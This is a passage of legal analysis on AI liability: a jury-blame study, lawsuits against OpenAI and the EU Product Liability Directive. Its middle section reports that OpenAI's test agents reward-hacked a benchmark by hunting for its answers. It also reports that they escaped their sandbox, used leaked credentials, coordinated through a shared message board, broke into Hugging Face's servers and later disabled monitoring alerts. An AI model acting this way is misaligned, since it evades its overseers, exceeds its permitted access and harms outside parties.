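If one of the civil cases goes to trial, jurors may have to divide the fault between the company and the person who used its chatbot. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people do this. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented accidents in which generative AI played a part: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, the leak of a manuscript and the loss of business data.

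The participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some of the legal rules that convert shares of fault into damages, watched a calculator apply them, and could change their answers.

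Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both accidents, 69 (36%) assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one. Participants were much more likely to do this for the lost data and the leaked manuscript, where the researchers had given the company a causal role, than for the kidnapping or the weight-loss plan.

The table shows what happened to that blame in three participants' second answers about the leaked manuscript. All three had at first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table also shows what each party would pay if the loss were $1 million and each paid only its own share.

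| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Company pays | Victim recovers at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $550,000 | $900,000 |
| Everybody's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $470,000 | $880,000 |
| Blame moves away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | $300,000 | $750,000 |

The third participant blamed the company less after learning that the AI could not be at fault, although the company had deployed it. If the user in that example had no money, the victim would recover only $300,000.

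Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", and how common it is depends on the measure. If the measure assumes that the company should take over the AI's whole share, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). But this counts the second participant above as a case of leakage, even though that participant only scaled up the remaining shares. If the measure allows for such scaling, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame away from companies, and those 26 answers are only about 7% of all the answers that passed the checks.

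Some states have legal thresholds at which a small change in fault greatly changes compensation. For example, a victim found half responsible may receive nothing. Participants rarely moved their answers across such a threshold after learning about it, and those who did gave reasons other than the threshold. The researchers conclude that lawmakers could protect victims by making any company or user who handled generative AI carelessly liable for the victim's full compensation, with little risk that jurors would change their findings to avoid the rule.

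None of the four accidents involved self-harm, and the participants read short summaries on their own instead of hearing witnesses and deliberating. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how a jury would respond to a grieving family. The chatbot cases also differ in a way that matters to the researchers' proposal, because the user and the victim are usually the same person. Any blame that moves away from the company could fall on the person who died and reduce what the family receives. Making each defendant liable for the whole compensation would not prevent this, because courts subtract the victim's share of the blame first.

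## OpenAI's agents and the intrusion at Hugging Face

The chatbot lawsuits concern software that OpenAI had released to the public. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was still testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and no customer was using them. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so product defect law, which applies to companies that sell or distribute products, fits the incident poorly. Lawyers who want to hold OpenAI responsible have turned instead to consumer protection law, public nuisance and computer crime statutes.

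### A search for the answers

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. In a case of reward hacking, some agents looked for the solutions instead of solving the exercises, and inferred that Hugging Face might be storing them. They reached the internet through a flaw in the test environment, found login details that strangers had left exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July.

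Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a later lawsuit's allegation that about 1,200 agents exchanged information on an improvised message board and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They allegedly took roughly 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, an average of about five a minute.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had also accessed five customer datasets but had not affected anything else its customers use. The agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The reported damage is therefore the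 loss of secrecy and the work of investigating and rebuilding, with no injury to anyone.

### What OpenAI had not considered

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to three things that happened to coincide: unsolvable tasks, agents that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned work.

OpenAI unintentionally set some impossible tasks. In one training exercise in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses such tasks under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". Like the delivery robot at an address where nobody is ever home, an agent that earns nothing for an honest report does better by cheating. If correctly reporting that a task was impossible earned half as much as completing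 it, a shortcut would be worth trying only if it worked more than half the time. But somebody would first have to identify the impossible tasks, or agents would earn the same partial reward for giving up on hard ones.

OpenAI wanted its agents to be persistent, because an agent that stops at the first error is of little use. In a post that Reece (2026) quotes, OpenAI writes that its agents rarely "gave up", even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they put in more reasoning effort. The oversight was that OpenAI's designers had treated some weak barriers around the agents as secure, when an agent that never gives up will eventually test every barrier it can reach.

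They had also treated the agents as separate. Each worked in its own isolated environment, but many shared a login to an internal store of software packages, and the agents began leaving each other notes there. This raises the risk considerably. Suppose each of 700 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out. A designer who assesses one agent at a time would call the environment fairly safe, yet the chance that at least one agent finds a way out is about 50%, and that agent can then leave a note telling the others how to do the same.

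OpenAI deliberately ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter, but not to leave out a monitor, which can raise an alarm without making the model look less capable. After the incident, OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the agents' work and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. A negligence claimant would start with the review system, because OpenAI had already built it.

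### Ten weeks of warnings

According to OpenAI's own chronology, impossible tasks, persistent agents and shared notes had already occurred together in May. This makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the package store and fails |
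| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for each other in the store |
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet through the store; around this time an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test but let the test continue |
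| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the store; staff discover the takeover and shut the store down |
| 7 July | Security tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |

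*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them. The alert of 27 June probably reflects worst on OpenAI. Its responders worked out that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but the staff on call still advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later OpenAI took the problem more seriously, but it mainly closed the routes it had found, and the agents found another the day after testing resumed. OpenAI had trained some of them while the first message board existed, which may be why they built a second one so quickly.

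OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or its significance. This would not help the company much in a civil case, because courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company. OpenAI's account also describes a failure of organisation, since one team had seen the message board in May. Similarly, an Uber manager's warning about lone operators had reached executives five days before the crash in Tempe.

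OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face to discover that its agents were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. California's lawyers allege that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says that its own monitoring tool alerted it on 19 July, and that the two companies then matched their evidence. The difference affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for its monitoring, but in both accounts OpenAI found out almost a week after the agents had finished.

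### California's case

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the two main OpenAI organisations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of rogue machines and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. That argument resembles a negligence claim, but the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance instead.

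California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state can sue under it without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended an attack, and without an injured claimant. It alleges in part that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also alleges that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's document on how it manages serious risks. If so, the state may not have to work out what a reasonable developer would have done in a new field, because it can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, much as prosecutors compared Cruise's report with the video.

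OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents according to Xinhua, or 28 according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). Either way, about two thirds were not public. According to Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), Bonta said that the incidents involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", and that OpenAI had not supplied the details his office needed to evaluate them. Without those details the total is hard to interpret, because an agent that fetched one web page and an agent that copied a foreign government's health records could each count as one incident.

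A public nuisance, such as a blocked road or a polluted river, interferes with rights that a whole community shares. The doctrine suits a design oversight in one respect, because a court can order the defendant to remove a continuing danger regardless of the defendant's state of mind when the danger began. Identifying the public right is difficult because an intrusion at one company is mainly a private wrong. The complaint therefore stresses that OpenAI's testing threatens every computer connected to the internet.

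Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends beyond roads and rivers. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that required paint manufacturers to pay for removing lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply public nuisance to the sale of opioids. The lead paint case helps Bonta, but he may have to show what OpenAI knew. The warnings from May and June would then matter as much as in a negligence case.

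Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also asks for restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, or $88 million if each of the 17,600 hostile actions did. Even the larger sum would probably worry OpenAI less than a court order controlling how it tests its models.

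*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He added that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

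The second point is a fair complaint about which company Bonta chose to sue, but a weak defence. Hand, the judge behind the barge formula, held in another tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), that a whole industry may be careless. The tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, and the fact that few other tugs had them did not excuse the owners. OpenAI will also find it harder to call the incident unforeseeable if every laboratory has identified the problem.

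The first point depends on disputed details. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and the complaint says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. By then OpenAI had published a long, candid technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, which included its own mistakes. The report doesn't necessarily contradict the complaint, because OpenAI could have been open about this incident and guarded about the other eighty.

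No trial has tested the state's allegations. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after being served to respond to a complaint, so a ruling on whether the claims are legally sound was unlikely before the end of 2026.

### A civil suit built on a hacking statute

An earlier suit relies more directly on criminal law. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also uses the Unfair Competition Law, under which a business practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law. Here that law is California's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone to access it. LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from doing so again.

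A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST does not own any of the computers, but it argues that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association whose staff had spent time countering an insurer's policy. LASST therefore has a reasonable chance on this point if it can show that its response to the incident was separate from preparing the lawsuit.

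Hugging Face would not have this problem, because Section 502 lets the owner of a computer sue for damages, including the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. A negligence claim might be harder, because California courts usually refuse compensation for purely financial losses in such cases, and lawyers could dispute whether copied files are damaged property.

Section 502 requires knowledge, and it is difficult to say whose knowledge that is. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

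Software is not a person in law, and a company ordinarily acquires knowledge through its people. If the agents' knowledge counted as the company's, LASST could probably prove it from the records, because OpenAI reports that its models' written reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the evaluators. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct. This resembles the rule that makes employers liable for their employees, but an "agent" in law is a person or company that acts for another, which is not what the word means in engineering.

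Willful blindness is also a poor description of an oversight. In American law, it generally means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. An engineer who never imagined that test programs would leave each other notes did not deliberately avoid finding out. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June were closer to willful blindness because they knew about the message board, but LASST would have to show that they suspected an intrusion outside the company and chose not to look. From the available record, they seem more likely to have misjudged how serious the alert was.

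### What section 1714.46 leaves open

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the agents, and no human, decided to enter Hugging Face's systems.

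The section removes a defence but does not create a new claim. A negligence plaintiff must still prove every element, and LASST must still prove knowledge under section 502. Defendants keep their other defences and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The exception for foreseeability is large, because much the same facts can support the forbidden argument and a permitted one. OpenAI may not argue that it escapes liability because the agents acted on their own, but it may argue that no reasonable developer would have expected isolated agents to build a message board and pool their discoveries. Judges will have to distinguish the two arguments. The permitted one should not protect OpenAI from liability here, since it fails on the facts after 26 May, but it could protect a company whose agents did something similar without any warning.

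The provision also does not settle how to divide responsibility among several companies. The question hardly arose in the July incident because OpenAI had developed the models, run the test and managed the environment, although another company had written the software for the package store. It would be harder to answer if a bank used OpenAI's model inside a third company's tools and the resulting agent broke into a supplier's network. The bank, OpenAI and the toolmaker could each blame the others' design choices, and the provision expressly allows evidence of their comparative fault.

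Its scope is also uncertain in public cases, because it refers to harm to the plaintiff, which fits a company with damaged servers better than a state seeking to protect the public. It does not affect a prosecution, where the main obstacle is the lack of the required state of mind.

### Why the federal hacking law fits badly

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Security researchers have long criticised it as too broad, but *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why it may be too narrow here. Most of its offences involve intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what that authorisation allows. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised.

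In the Hugging Face intrusion, those facts were that agents had left the test environment, were using other people's login details and had entered another company's servers. OpenAI says none of its staff knew this between 11 and 13 July. The failure to notice made the intrusion possible, but it also keeps the intrusion outside the statute. A company with better monitoring that watched the intrusion for an hour before stopping it might in theory face greater legal risk.

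The Act also lets some victims sue for compensation, but Congress excluded claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware or software. Hugging Face therefore could not sue under the Act by arguing only that OpenAI had built its test environment badly.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, took a different view of the facts in Senate testimony the week before Johnson's article appeared on 2 October. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on the incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment" that included the defendant's confession. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it now stands.

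Bailey is right under current law, because nobody in the real case knew that the servers belonged to somebody else. Ohm's comparison works well for the conduct, since reaching the servers, copying the code and using the stolen credentials are what hackers do, and the victim is no better off because software did it. But replacing the software with an employee also adds the missing knowledge. An employee who did these things would know whose servers they weren't, and the law would attribute that knowledge to the company if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

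The comparison works better as an argument for changing the law. If companies replace employees with agents, a rule that depends on what an employee knew will apply less often, even when the harm stays the same. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, partly because computer-crime laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. But an amendment could be neutral if it covered anyone who launches a process they know may break into other people's computers and fails to supervise it. That would include a student who releases a self-copying program as well as a laboratory testing agents. It would also replace intent with something closer to recklessness, and Congress would have to decide whether it wants that for an offence that can lead to prison.

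### Whether repetition amounts to knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in privacy and AI governance, argued to Johnson that companies can no longer plead ignorance. On this view, only the organisation that had the first incident could say it did not know its agents could do this. After a second, third or fourth incident, another intrusion would be at least "knowing".

The argument treats knowledge of a danger as knowledge of a particular incident. It is attractive because we ordinarily judge people this way, for example when we doubt that a dog owner was surprised by a fourth bite. The federal statute, however, requires awareness of the facts that make a particular access unauthorised. After July, everybody at OpenAI knew that agents could break out of a test and into another company, but a person can know that without knowing that an agent has just done it.

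The distinction is harder to draw when a company runs many tests. Suppose that one test run in 10,000 ends in an intrusion, and that a company plans 50,000 runs. It should expect five intrusions, and the chance of none is under 1%. Its managers are then practically certain that their agents will break into somebody's computer, which looks very much like knowledge as the Model Penal Code defines it. Courts have usually been reluctant to reason this way. A company that builds many tunnels can be practically certain that some workers will die, but people don't generally say that it knowingly kills them. Courts tend to ask whether the defendant knew that harm would come to a particular victim or a small group.

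Earlier incidents matter more in the other categories. In negligence, one earlier incident of the same kind will often be enough to make the next one foreseeable. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and a record of earlier incidents is the natural way to prove it. Kajunju's argument therefore does not support a charge under the federal hacking law, but it is more than enough to support a civil claim, and perhaps enough for punitive damages like those the Tesla jury awarded.

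An earlier incident counts as notice only if someone knew about it by July. OpenAI found many of the episodes after that, when it reviewed records of millions of runs with better methods, so not all of the 80 incidents count as warnings. The most useful document in California's case may be a list of the dates on which employees first learned of each one. Even without such a list, the sightings of 26 May and 27 June show that the July incident was not the first to be noticed, so OpenAI would struggle to claim Kajunju's exception for a company taken by surprise.

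Knowledge can also be scattered across a company. One team saw the message board in May, the responders in June saw the network activity, and the leaders in July apparently saw neither clearly. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew to decide what the bank knew. Later courts have been wary of combining employees' knowledge to find an intention that no individual had. For OpenAI, the combined knowledge would show more clearly that the company knew of a danger inside its own network than that it knew of an attack on Hugging Face.

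From the autumn onwards, nobody could say that OpenAI had overlooked the danger. Citing the complaint, Headwaters Wire reports that the company announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. Boone adds that in early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Any later intrusion would follow months of investigation at the highest level of the company, and a court would have to decide whether the new safeguards were good enough.

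### When reasonable care is not enough

All these categories require the claimant to show fault: a false promise, a guilty state of mind or a missing precaution. The alternative is strict liability, which American courts already impose for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement, the activity must be uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

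Suppose a security test is worth $15,000 to a company but, even after every precaution worth its cost, has a 0.4% chance of causing $5 million of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $20,000, so on average the test does more harm than good. Another layer of isolation would cost $30,000 and reduce the expected harm by only $10,000, so reasonable care does not require it. Negligence law gives the company no reason to cancel the test, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing if the accident happens. Under strict liability, the company would have a reason to cancel, because it would expect to pay more in damages than the test is worth to it.

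Strict liability would also mean that victims did not have to prove what went wrong inside somebody else's laboratory. Hugging Face could show from its own records that OpenAI's agents had been on its servers, but only OpenAI had the record of what its staff decided on 27 June. Even the attorney general, who can issue subpoenas, complains that he has not received the details of most incidents. A small business with a compromised website is much less likely to get them.

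The existing doctrine of strict liability would still be an awkward fit, because it covers physical harm and the known damage at Hugging Face was to secrecy and working time. An intrusion that shut down a hospital's equipment would qualify more easily. Reasonable care may also have been enough to prevent the attack in July. OpenAI could have run its review system, stopped using a shared login or ended the test after the June alert, and California's whole case is that the attack was preventable. OpenAI's report supports strict liability better than the state's complaint does. OpenAI writes that no single control should be assumed to be fully robust and that agents can find new vulnerabilities at machine speed. If several layers of protection can still fail against more capable agents, some risk will remain after every reasonable precaution.

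The main argument against strict liability is that these tests are a precaution, which OpenAI takes to find out what a model can do before the public gets it. If a company had to pay for every accident during testing but only for careless ones after release, it would have a reason to test less and release sooner. To avoid that, strict liability would also have to cover intrusions by released agents, which would extend it to far more companies, including many that use an agent they didn't train.

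Congress could settle this by passing a law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill on the liability of AI companies. To cover cases like Hugging Face's, a law would have to treat stolen data and repair costs as harm and apply to models that nobody has sold. Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays when a developer's model and a customer's tools both contributed to the harm. Making the developer pay first, with a right to recover a share from the customer, would be simplest for the victim, who may be able to identify the model but not the reason it escaped.

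## The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

Congress has yet to decide whether AI companies should pay for harm that nobody can trace to carelessness. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, makes companies pay for such harm when a defective product causes it, and it expressly covers software. Member states must write its rules into their own laws by 9 December 2026.

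Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the victim must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that anybody was careless. The rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day under neither the new directive nor the old one, so the EU corrected it in May 2026.

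Suppose a South Korean company starts selling a tidying robot in Germany in January 2027. It trained the robot on recordings from thousands of homes. The recordings showed children standing, sitting and crawling in plain view, but none hiding under a blanket. When a three-year-old hides under one, the robot mistakes the blanket for laundry, grips it and breaks the child's wrist. It also pulls a tablet and a laptop off a table.

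### Software, services and information

Article 4 defines a product as any movable item and includes software. The recitals, which are numbered explanations before the articles, specify that software includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be of little use in Europe.

According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of digital files. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker would argue that the advice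 was information. The victim could reply that the column contained one fixed mistake, while a tendency to give dangerous advice is a property of the program. The victim seems to have the better argument, because the recitals describe software as able to cause damage "through its execution", but it will be hard to distinguish a defect in the program from wrong information.

Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the robot's vision software came from volunteers, the company, not the volunteers, would be liable for defects in it. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that the exemption would cover a free tool on a company's own website. Article 4 supports this view because it treats free supply as commercial if it forms part of a business.

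### What makes a product defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what this family expected. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. The recitals count lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children as foreseeable use, and it is predictable that a small child may hide under a blanket.

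At this stage, it does not matter whether the engineers should have thought of this. The parents don't have to propose a safer design, as they would under the American Restatement, although European courts often consider one when deciding how much safety people may expect. A warning in the manual to keep children away would not make an otherwise defective robot safe.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. Suppose the robot left the factory with a gentle grip and learned to grip harder because the family's heavy bedding kept slipping. The recitals make the company liable for this too, because it designed a product that could develop unexpected behaviour.

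Article 11 normally lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The manufacturer loses this defence if the defect is within its control and comes from software, an update or a missing safety update. That control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If the company learned of the accident and sent a fix only to newer models, it could not escape liability to the next family by arguing that their robot had been safe by the standards of its launch. The directive does not require manufacturers to issue updates, but it makes them liable when the lack of one leaves a product unsafe. The manufacturer is not responsible for an update that the owner failed to install.

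Under Article 7, a product cannot be found defective only because a better version was released later, so OpenAI's return to a less sycophantic model would not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. A recall is relevant evidence but creates no presumption of a defect.

### The losses and the people who pay for them

Article 6 limits compensation to certain kinds of harm. The family's losses would divide as follows.

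| Loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the wrist | €6,000 | Yes |
| Therapy for the child's diagnosed anxiety disorder | €3,000 | Yes |
| The family's tablet | €400 | Yes |
| Recovery of family photographs from the tablet | €600 | Yes, unless a free backup existed |
| A laptop used only for work | €1,500 | No |
| The robot itself | €2,500 | No |

The family can recover €10,000, plus compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it. Under Austria's old rules, Januschewsky notes, owners bore the first €500 of property damage, so the family would have recovered nothing for the tablet alone. Somewhat oddly, the directive covers a laptop used for both work and private life, but not files with the same mixed use.

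Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised and affects the victim's general state of health. This would cover some injuries in the California chatbot cases, but not distress without a diagnosis. Hugging Face could claim nothing for the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, because only natural persons have a right to compensation and the directive covers destroying or corrupting data, not copying it.

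Because the manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8 also lets the parents sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, they can sue the firm that stores and dispatches the robots. A shop is liable only if it fails to name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month. The maker of a defective component, such as the vision software, is also liable, and so is anyone who substantially modifies the robot outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market. The parents can claim the full sum from any liable company, which can then try to recover part of it from the others.

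Article 13 of the directive would have changed the result in the Key Largo case, because a third party's fault, such as the driver's, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Tesla would have owed all of the roughly $130 million in compensatory damages instead of a third. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for such losses.

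The fault of the victim, or of someone the victim is responsible for, can reduce compensation. The robot company might argue that the parents should have watched their child, but on this wording that would not reduce her compensation, because a three-year-old is not responsible for her parents. National law may still let the company recover a share of the compensation from them.

### How the parents would prove their case

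The parents start with the hospital records and the robot's video. To obtain more evidence under Article 9, they need only present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read them, and can require the company to present the evidence in a form that outsiders understand. According to the recitals, the company may have to compile new documents from its records.

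This may be the most useful step for the victim of an oversight. A list of the situations in the training data and the tests would show that nobody had included a hidden child. An expert could then put a doll under a blanket 50 times and count how often the robot grips the doll's arm. If it did so 19 times, the parents would have strong evidence and little need for a presumption.

If the evidence is less clear, Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect in four situations.

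| Situation | In the robot case |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | The company withholds its test records |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The grip exceeds a legal limit, or a legally required log is missing |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The parties would dispute this |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect is likely | Experts cannot explain why the software took the blanket for laundry |

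The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The robot company would reply that its machine did what it was built to do, which was to pick up blankets. The same is true of most design oversights, so this presumption could be less useful than it looks. The parents would answer that a household appliance that breaks a child's wrist has malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. They are probably right about this accident, but a subtler failure, such as braking slightly late, would be harder to call obvious.

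The last presumption lowers the standard of proof. Suppose a national court normally requires 90% certainty of a defect, and the evidence makes one 65% probable. The parents would ordinarily lose, but if the court accepts that proof is excessively difficult, they need to show only that a defect is likely. 65% should then be enough, although the directive gives no figure. The parents must explain why proof is difficult, but they don't have to prove the difficulty or describe how the AI works. The presumption does not help a claimant who has no evidence.

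Once the parents have established a defect, the court must presume that it caused any harm of a kind typical of such defects. A broken wrist is typical of a defect that makes a machine grip an arm as if it were laundry. The anxiety disorder is less clear because it could have other causes, and the parents may need a psychologist's evidence. The families in the chatbot cases would find causation even harder to prove. A court can also presume causation when the claimant would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, but the uncertainty about a suicide concerns the person at least as much as the program.

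The company may rebut any of these presumptions, but it cannot exclude its liability by contract. The parents have three years to sue from the date they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. Their right normally expires ten years after the robot reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### A defect that nobody could discover

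The development-risk defence in Article 11 protects a manufacturer that proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anybody to discover the defect. This is much harder for the company to prove than it would be for the parents to prove, in a negligence case, that the danger was foreseeable.

The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company's engineers knew. The Court of Justice held this in 1997 under the old directive. In that case, the advocate general gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal, whose findings a European manufacturer could not be expected to know. AI researchers mostly publish online and in English, so few of their findings would be inaccessible.

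The recitals refer to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so new knowledge can also defeat a defence after the sale. If the company can still send updates, a defence that was good when the robot went on sale in 2027 could fail after somebody publishes the problem in 2029.

Courts applying the 1985 directive have disagreed about what must be undiscoverable. In 2001 the English High Court rejected the defence in claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from donated blood. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, and the judge held that this was enough to rule out the defence, even though for part of the period no test could find the virus in a particular bag. Two years earlier an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, because no available test could have detected the virus in that donation.

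Under the English approach, the defence would fail for AI whenever the class of failure was known, and experts have long known that learned software can fail in conditions absent from its training. Under the Amsterdam approach, the company would have to show only that nobody could have found this particular failure. It would still lose, because an afternoon of testing with a doll and a blanket would have revealed the defect. Under Article 11, the defence fails if the defect could have been discovered, even if nobody had predicted it.

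The two readings lead to different results when testing is very unlikely to reveal a fault. Suppose the robot normally recognises a hidden child, but a rare combination of fabric, light and posture makes it fail once in a billion grips. Ten million simulated grips would have only a 1% chance of revealing the fault. Yet 200,000 robots that each grip 50 objects a day would injure about four children a year. The company would argue that no existing method could have found the fault, while the parents would argue that the company knew such faults were likely to exist and sold the robots anyway.

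The company can argue that lawmakers kept the defence without an exception for AI. If the defence failed merely because neural networks are known to make strange mistakes, it would be useless to anyone who uses one. It could still cover a new class of failure. In 2013 researchers reported that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify it. A manufacturer whose product failed this way some years earlier could have argued that nobody knew of the danger.

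The recital on unexpected behaviour favours the parents, as does a 2009 airbag judgment by the BGH, Germany's highest civil court. The court held that the relevant danger is the general risk associated with the chosen design, not the specific fault that caused the injury. This seems the better reading, provided that courts describe the risk more narrowly than "AI makes mistakes" but more broadly than "this child under this blanket in this light". A suitable description would be "the vision system may miss a person hidden by household objects", because it describes the design the company chose and any competent engineer could have tested for it.

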